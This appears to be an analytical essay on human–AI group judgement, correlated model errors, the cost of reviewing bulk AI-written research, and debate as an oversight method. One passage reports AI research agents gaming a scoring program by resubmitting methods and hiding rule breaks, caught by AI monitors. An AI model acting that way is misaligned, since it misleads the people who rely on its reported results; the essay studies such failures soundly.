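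If five members judge an argument, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. Now suppose three of the five are copies of one AI model that always give the same verdict, and the other two are people. The majority verdict is then always the model's, which is right 70% of the time, and the two people's votes never change the result. If the group discusses the argument before voting, the two people also have to defend their views against three fluent members who agree with each other.

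### Following reasons and following numbers

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Each participant answered after several people who were secretly working for Asch and usually all gave the same wrong answer. On average, participants went along with them in 37% of trials, according to *More Isn't Always Better*. The task was so easy that social pressure was the obvious explanation, as *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In a 2019 replication with 76 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, described in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, 59% conformed at least once.

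Nobody in Asch's experiment gave a reason for the wrong answer, so participants can't have learned from the others' reasons. Psychologists distinguish two other ways a group can sway someone, both of them forms of conformity. In informational influence, people treat the others' answers as evidence about what's right. In normative influence, they go along to avoid standing out.

AIs seem to exert mostly informational influence. According to *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, people reliably treat computers and robots as sources of evidence, especially on difficult or rushed tasks, but feel social pressure from them only in some conditions, such as when the machines look human.

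Treating others' verdicts as evidence is often sensible, but how much those verdicts add depends on whether the advisers reached them separately. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, they are right in 93% of the cases where they all agree. If they are copies that always agree, they are right only 70% of the time. The reader sees the same three votes in both cases. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) stress in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimously wrong panel looks the same as a unanimously right one. They also show that disagreement can be misleading. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent 61% of the time.

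### Panels of one, three and five AIs

*More Isn't Always Better* reports an experiment in which 348 people in Japan took advice from panels of AIs. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three subjects: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered, read the advice and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Participants knew their advisers were AIs.

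Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time. On the income task, final accuracy was 73.7% for people with three advisers and 70.6% for people with one. People with three advisers also did better than people with one on the dating task (median accuracy 68% versus 64%), but not clearly better on the reoffending task. Five advisers weren't significantly better than one on any task. The majority of five independent advisers with 70% accuracy would be right 84% of the time, but these advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases and probably shared many mistakes.

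The next table shows how often participants switched to the majority answer of a three-AI panel when their own first answer differed from it.

| Task | AIs right, all agreed | AIs right, one dissented | AIs wrong, all agreed | AIs wrong, one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

People switched far more often when the AIs all agreed, but about as often when the AIs were wrong as when they were right. The switching rates give a d' between about −0.2 and 0.5, so agreement mostly shifted people's criterion, making them more willing to follow the AIs. Accuracy still improved because the AIs were usually right when they agreed. People also became more confident when the AIs were unanimous and less confident when they were split.

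It's hard to tell how much of this was social pressure. One participant wrote that "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring", and another that the majority seemed more likely to be correct. For 88 of the participants, the advisers had photographs, names and a chatty tone. This made no difference to accuracy or reliance, which suggests people were mainly treating agreement as evidence.

### Three AIs in a group chat

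People may respond differently when the AIs talk to them over several rounds. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, found that several AIs with the same opinion changed people's views more than a single AI did, and made them feel more pressure. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, varied how many of the AIs disagreed with the person. The 127 participants, from Britain and the United States, each discussed two statements with three copies of GPT-4o, which they knew were AIs. One statement was factual, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and the other was a matter of opinion, such as whether customers should always tip.

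Participants rated their agreement from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of its four rounds. In one condition, all three AIs argued against the participant's first opinion throughout. In another, one AI opposed it and two supported it. In the last, one AI opposed it in the first two rounds, two did in the third, and all three did in the fourth.

| AIs opposing the participant | Average change, in either direction | Net move away from first opinion | Changed sides at least once |
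|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 31 points | 12 points | 46% |
| One of three | 24 points | 13 points | 26% |
| One, growing to three | 18 points | 3 points | 37% |

These figures are for factual statements, and the two columns of points are calculated from Lee and Lee's published coefficients. People's opinions swung the most when they faced three opponents, but they didn't clearly move further towards the AIs' side. Neither the net moves nor the shares of people who changed sides differed significantly between conditions. On matters of opinion, only 9% to 12% of people changed sides.

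Lee and Lee told each AI whether to support or oppose the participant, regardless of who was right, so a participant who correctly said that koalas aren't bears could face three AIs arguing that they are. The researchers measured how far opinions moved, not whether they became more accurate, so their results can't show whether the AIs corrected more people than they misled.

Some participants became suspicious of the unanimous AIs. One wrote, "It looked coordinated or scripted; why is no one raising a counterpoint?" People rated the AIs as more trustworthy when only one opposed them, though that may be partly because the other two agreed with them. By the end, people who had watched the opposition grow were more confident than people who had faced a single opponent throughout. In a shorter paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee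 suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. In this case the growing agreement wasn't evidence, because the AIs changed sides only when the researchers' program changed their instructions.

### Quiz teams with two AI teammates

People resisted wrong AIs much better in a quiz tournament. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recruited 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and chose two AI teammates for each round from a pool of 16. The players knew these teammates were AIs, but not which models they were or how good they were. On the questions teams answered together, the people first agreed on an answer. They then saw each AI's answer, explanation and stated confidence, and gave a final answer.

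One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen. One AI made an arithmetic mistake and said carbon, with 93% confidence. The other said nitrogen, with 87% confidence, and the team kept its answer.

Teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. An AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, so people were moving towards right answers rather than just copying AIs at random. They gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time.

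The 1.7% over-reliance rate rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. The 1.7% represents only about ten cases, so the higher figure is imprecise. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other AI was right, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall.

These teams had advantages that readers of philosophical arguments lack. A good quiz answer is often easy to recognise once someone suggests it, and players could learn from their results. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Teams that relied on the AIs' stated confidence were right only 52.3% of the time. Gor and colleagues observed the games without varying whether the AIs agreed, so harder questions might explain some of the mistakes.

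### Forty rounds of describing one shape

AI members can also change the words a group uses, even when nobody is arguing for a conclusion. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 play a description game for 40 rounds. In each round, randomly paired players each wrote a sentence describing the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. They then saw their partner's sentence and earned more when the two sentences were more similar. Players knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs there were.

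| Share of AIs in the group | Number of people | Similarity of final descriptions (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

With a few AIs, the group agreed slightly more than people did alone, and its description was like a human's, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". When a third or half of the members were AIs, agreement was weaker. With three-quarters, the group agreed strongly again, but its description was like an AI's, with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The AIs had started with similar sentences and changed them less than people did.

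The figure had no correct description, so players could move only towards each other. People in the group with the most AIs were less happy with the final description than people in the group with the fewest. In the other groups, people were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it. This reluctance disappeared in the group with the most AIs, but that result comes from six people. The numbers of participants imply that the researchers ran only one group for each share of AIs, so the dip in the middle could be due to the particular people in those groups. The dip vanished when the researchers used a weaker model at the 33.3% share.

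Something similar could happen to a panel discussing a difficult argument. If most members are AIs that call a system's behaviour "aligned", the human members may adopt the word too, and find it harder to say that the system behaves well only when someone is watching.

### A dissenter, an early answer or different models

Adding one dissenting AI is the remedy with the most evidence. In *More Isn't Always Better*, which used panels of five AIs, people who initially disagreed with the AI majority switched to its answer less often if one AI dissented. Averaged over the three tasks, they adopted wrong majority answers 46% of the time instead of 59%. But they also adopted right ones 53% of the time instead of 77%, so the dissenter seems to have made people more cautious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is rough because the researchers didn't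 choose when an AI would dissent, and AIs probably disagree more on harder cases. When the AIs split three to two, reading their advice didn't significantly improve people's accuracy.

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), an AI tried to persuade 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. For most of them, a second AI took part as a fellow listener, and the researchers controlled how it responded. When the second AI held out, people's attitudes changed less than when there was no second AI. When it gave in halfway through, people rated the persuader as more persuasive than when it held out, but not significantly more than when there was no second AI. A sceptical AI might therefore protect readers against a flawed argument, but in this study the persuader was giving good advice.

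Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AIs' answers. Buçinca and colleagues found that a set of similar devices, including this one, reduced over-reliance on a single AI. Participants in the AI panels, the group chats and the quiz all answered first, so these experiments can't show how they would have done otherwise. Answering first clearly doesn't fully protect people, since those on the income task still switched to a wrong answer 79% of the time when three AIs agreed on it. It can also make people hold on to a mistake, which may have happened when one AI repeated a quiz team's wrong answer.

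Using different models probably wouldn't make the AIs' verdicts much more independent, because Kohli found that models from different companies make much the same mistakes. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both report that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in maths tutoring sessions and agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the human reference answers.

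A panel with different models should also collect each model's verdict before the models see one another's. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that AI members of a group follow their peers more than people do, and that following a worse majority even once could wipe out the benefit of working together. None of these experiments tested whether people judge better when the AIs on their panel run on different models. The quiz teams' AIs ran on various models and still sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

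The AIs may also rely on the same evidence as the people on the panel. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, call overlooking this overlap correlation neglect. Suppose a reviewer thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then reads a paper that doubles the odds in its favour, raising its probability to 67%. An AI that has read only the same paper also endorses the claim. If the reviewer counts the AI's verdict as new evidence and doubles the odds again, she reaches 80%, although she has learned nothing new. In their model, a more capable AI can make someone who neglects the correlation less accurate.

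## What careful group review costs when AI produces research in bulk

A panel can guard against some of these problems by collecting separate verdicts, talking in small groups and voting again. That takes several hours of people's time for each argument. Reviewers can spend that long when a big decision depends on one argument, but perhaps not when they have thousands to review. AI systems can write arguments much faster than people can read them.

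### A thousand arguments

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 AI-written arguments, 200 of them flawed, and need half an hour to read each one. A reader working alone catches 60% of the flawed arguments and wrongly rejects 20% of the sound ones. If one person reads each argument, the review takes 500 hours. The readers catch 120 flawed arguments, miss 80 and reject 160 sound ones.

If three people read each argument separately and the majority decides, the job takes 1,500 hours. The panel catches about 130 flawed arguments and rejects about 83 sound ones. Compared with a single reader, it takes 1,000 more hours and rejects 77 fewer sound arguments, but catches only about ten more flawed ones. Reviewers can reach the same verdicts in 1,176 hours if the third person reads an argument only when the first two disagree, which happens 352 times.

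Discussion adds more hours. Suppose groups of three read each argument and discuss it for half an hour, catching 80% of flawed arguments and wrongly rejecting 10% of sound ones. Those rates are guesses, since nobody has measured them for AI-written arguments. Reviewing every argument this way would take 3,000 hours. Triage takes less time. Two people read each argument, and their verdict stands if they agree. If they disagree, a third person reads it and all three discuss it.

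| Procedure | Hours of people's time | Flawed arguments caught (of 200) | Sound arguments rejected (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 500 | 120 | 160 |
| Three readers, majority vote | 1,500 | 130 | 83 |
| Two readers, and a third if they disagree | 1,176 | 130 | 83 |
| A group of three discusses every argument | 3,000 | 160 | 80 |
| Triage: a group discusses only disputed arguments | 1,704 | 149 | 58 |

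Triage catches nearly as many flawed arguments as full discussion and takes 57% as much time. It also rejects fewer sound ones, because two separate readers rarely both reject a sound argument. These figures assume that readers make independent mistakes and that groups handle disputed arguments as well as any others. Disputed arguments are probably harder, so triage would do somewhat worse in practice.

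Its main weakness is that nobody discusses the 32 flawed arguments that fool both readers. If the readers' mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, that number rises to 46. Replacing the first two readers with AIs would save 1,000 hours of reading, but AI judges make many of the same mistakes as each other, so an even larger number of flawed arguments would get through without a person reading them.

Reviewers could give new groups of three a random sample of the arguments that both readers accepted. In the original example, both readers accepted 544 arguments, and a sample of 100 would contain about six flawed ones. The groups would spend 300 hours on the sample and catch about five of the six, but they would also reject about nine sound arguments. Because most of the rejections would be false alarms, the sample would give a poor estimate of how many flaws the first two readers had missed.

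### What reviewers' time costs

Half an hour is very little time to review a research paper. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated that researchers wrote about 21.8 million reviews for academic journals in 2020. Surveys suggest that a review takes about six hours, or about 130 million hours in total. The American reviewers' share was worth about $1.5 billion, though journals rarely pay for it. These figures are rough because Aczel and colleagues estimated the number of reviews from the number of published articles, using assumed rejection rates. *Scientific sinkhole*, which surveyed reviewers directly, reports about four hours for a first review and two for a second review of the same paper.

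If each reading in the example took six hours, triage would take 14,640 hours. That is more than eight years of full-time work for one American academic, and would cost about $1 million at the hourly wage Aczel and colleagues used. A half-hour discussion would then add only about 8% to a group's hours, whereas it would double them if each member read for just half an hour. So if an argument deserves three careful readers, it usually makes sense to have them talk too, provided they record their own verdicts first.

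Even three readers may be too few. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders. They cite earlier research in which only 17% to 37% of the variation in individual reviewers' scores came from differences between the applications. If that share is r, the average score of k reviewers has a reliability of

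k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Researchers usually call a reliability of 0.75 good, and reaching it would take 6 to 15 reviewers per application. If each of those reviewers spent half an hour on each argument, reviewing 1,000 arguments would take 3,000 to 7,500 hours, not counting discussion. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports similarly low reliability, 0.19 to 0.23, from several studies, though two others found much better agreement.

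Choosing different reviewers probably wouldn't help much, because reviewers' stable tendencies explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement in the Norwegian data. Hesselberg and colleagues expect only small improvements from clearer criteria and more structured review forms. Reliable ratings can also be inaccurate, since 15 reviewers may agree because they share a mistake.

Many funders have a panel discuss applications after some of its members have scored them. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, discussion generally brings reviewers' scores closer together, but some studies estimate that it changes whether a proposal gets funded in only 10% to 13% of cases. At that rate, if three people discussed each of 1,000 arguments for half an hour, they would spend 1,500 person-hours and change 100 to 130 verdicts, or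 12 to 15 person-hours per changed verdict. Some of those changes might be for the worse.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites research in which panel discussions reduced disagreement among the members but didn't make the final score more reliable. Presumably each panel's members came to agree with each other, but another panel might have settled on a different score. Agreement after a discussion therefore doesn't prove that the discussion was worth the reviewers' time.

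### A conference that doubled in size

Theoretical computer scientists already have more papers to review than they can comfortably handle. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of their leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. The public list for STOC 2027 has 1,665. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers say that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or why they matter.

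The committee has 99 members. If three of them reviewed each paper, spending six hours each, every member would have to review about 50 papers, or 300 hours of work, between the November deadline and the decisions in February. Outside reviewers will do some of this work, but they are busy too. Submissions to two other theory conferences grew by 50% and 66% in a year, and submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, grew from 20,000 to 60,000.

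STOC responded with several rules, which it describes as experiments. Each author can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use language models but have to say how. An author must record a 20 to 30 minute video explaining the paper. The committee hasn't announced its decisions yet, so it's too early to say how well the rules work.

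The five-paper limit takes up no reviewer time, because it stops the extra papers from being submitted. Submissions still more than doubled, exceeding the 1,200 to 1,600 that the organisers had thought likely. The limit also excludes an author's sixth paper whether it is sound or flawed. ICLR has a similar rule for papers whose authors include no reviewers. The year before, the conference rejected a quarter of these papers without a full review, but it says that many others were excellent.

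The video shifts work from reviewers to authors. Watching all 1,665 videos would take about 700 hours, but under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* reviewers don't have to watch any, and they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. A video is evidence that the author understands the argument, but people can understand a flawed argument and believe it. Still, explaining a policy step by step makes people less sure that they understand it, so some authors may find gaps while preparing their talks.

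A company that uses AI to produce thousands of arguments could apply the same rule and accept only those that a staff member can explain and defend. It could then accept no more arguments than its staff can understand, and it would reject any sound argument that none of them can follow.

### Automating the testable research first

STOC's papers mostly contain proofs, which experts can check line by line and computers can increasingly check too. Reviewers of conceptual research can't check it this way. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. Some work only has to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. In sciences such as biology and physics, people use judgement to interpret experiments and calculations, but new data can show that they were wrong. For conceptual research, he says, the main test is "just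 thinking about it", and nobody reveals the right answer afterwards.

Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can check an idea, not by how hard it was to think of. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. His examples are philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debates, where people have disagreed for a long time without resolving much. He also includes parts of alignment research, such as theories of what an agent is and overall plans for building AI safely.

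He also points out that people rarely judge a piece of work on its content alone. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it's detailed and consistent, and because Bob doesn't seem able to invent such a good story. If Bob were far cleverer, the same alibi would be weaker evidence. Similarly, researchers usually know that a colleague is trying to get things right, but they have less reason to assume this of an AI, so they have to rely more on the argument itself, which takes more time.

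Carlsmith proposes automating the testable parts of alignment research first, then using that research to find better ways to check the conceptual parts. For example, AIs could run many debate experiments in fields with known answers. Researchers could also plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI help people find them. He thinks this would work best on narrow philosophical questions, where philosophers often agree about whether an objection is good even if they disagree about the big questions.

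The plan would also leave more human time for the arguments that need it. With 3,000 hours, reviewers can spend three hours on each of 1,000 pieces of research. If programs can check 900 of them, reviewers have 30 hours for each of the other 100.

Researchers have already automated some of the testable work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that make small models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The agents proposed 1,660 methods, and a program scored each one. The best of these beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

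Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, so their work cost at most about $9,600. If people paid $150 an hour had read a half-hour description of every method, the reading would have cost about $124,500. This wasn't necessary because the scores showed which methods were worth a closer look. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Even with scores, AI monitors had to check for cheating, which they found in 2.4% of the runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid that they had broken a rule.

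Bowkis and colleagues object, more basically, that testable research contains a lot of untestable judgement. An AI checking another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the results. Somebody then has to judge what the results mean for the model's behaviour after release, because researchers can't safely release it to find out.

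Carlsmith accepts that a case for a system's safety is partly conceptual. He is cautiously optimistic that people can, without much AI help, do the conceptual work needed to build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers. That AI would then help with the rest. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that reviewers would know whether that AI was good enough. A reviewer can often check a flaw that an AI points out, but can't easily check an AI's claim that it found none.

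### How much judgement debate needs

Debate between AIs might reduce how much a judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how many bits of a debate the judge has to look at, where each bit answers one yes-or-no question. Suppose one AI, Alice, claims that a long calculation has a certain result and writes down the outcome of every step. Her opponent, Bob, names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's outcome for that step, and the two earlier values it depends on. If the outcome doesn't follow from those values, Bob wins.

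For a calculation with s steps, this takes

log₂(s) + 3

bits. A calculation with about a million steps needs 23 bits, and doubling its length adds only one. A judge also can't do much better. Someone who asks 20 yes-or-no questions, choosing each in light of the earlier answers, can reach only about a million different places, so a judge needs about 20 questions if any of a million bits might matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this kind of saving is possible for every problem that debate can efficiently settle, which includes any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

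The number of bits doesn't measure how much of a person's time is needed, however. Most of the 23 bits only tell the judge where to look, and the judge then checks one simple logical operation. In a debate about machine consciousness, the disputed step might be whether a perfect simulation of a brain has experiences, and the judge could think about that for a week without settling it. Like earlier theoretical results on debate, the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find a mistake if there is one. The researchers list debaters with limited computing power and questions that depend on human judgement as open problems.

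Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, drop the assumption of unlimited power and model human judgement as something the debaters can consult. They find that the work required depends on how easily a mistake in one part of an argument would overturn its conclusion. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support a claim, and everyone agrees that the claim is true if a majority do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of the papers don't support it although Alice says they do. Without knowing which ones, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one by picking at random from the papers she says support the claim.

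If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could overturn her argument, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is this fragile.

Alice may have to defend each paper with further evidence, and that evidence with more evidence. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of success at each of three such levels, he has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching a false claim on each try. A person judges one small claim at the end of each try, so about 190 judgements would give a 95% chance of catching the false claim. Checking everything could take nearly a million judgements if each claim rested on 99 others. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it uses only people's verdicts and no information about how they reach them.

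This is a problem for arguments in which every premise has to be true. If a conclusion depends on 20 premises, each of those depends on 20 more, and so on for three levels, Bob's chance of catching a false claim could be as low as one in 8,000, and raising it to 95% could take about 24,000 judgements. Many philosophical arguments have this form. Writers could reduce the checking needed by finding several independent reasons for the conclusion, so that it still holds if one of them fails. All of these counts assume that people judge the small claims correctly.
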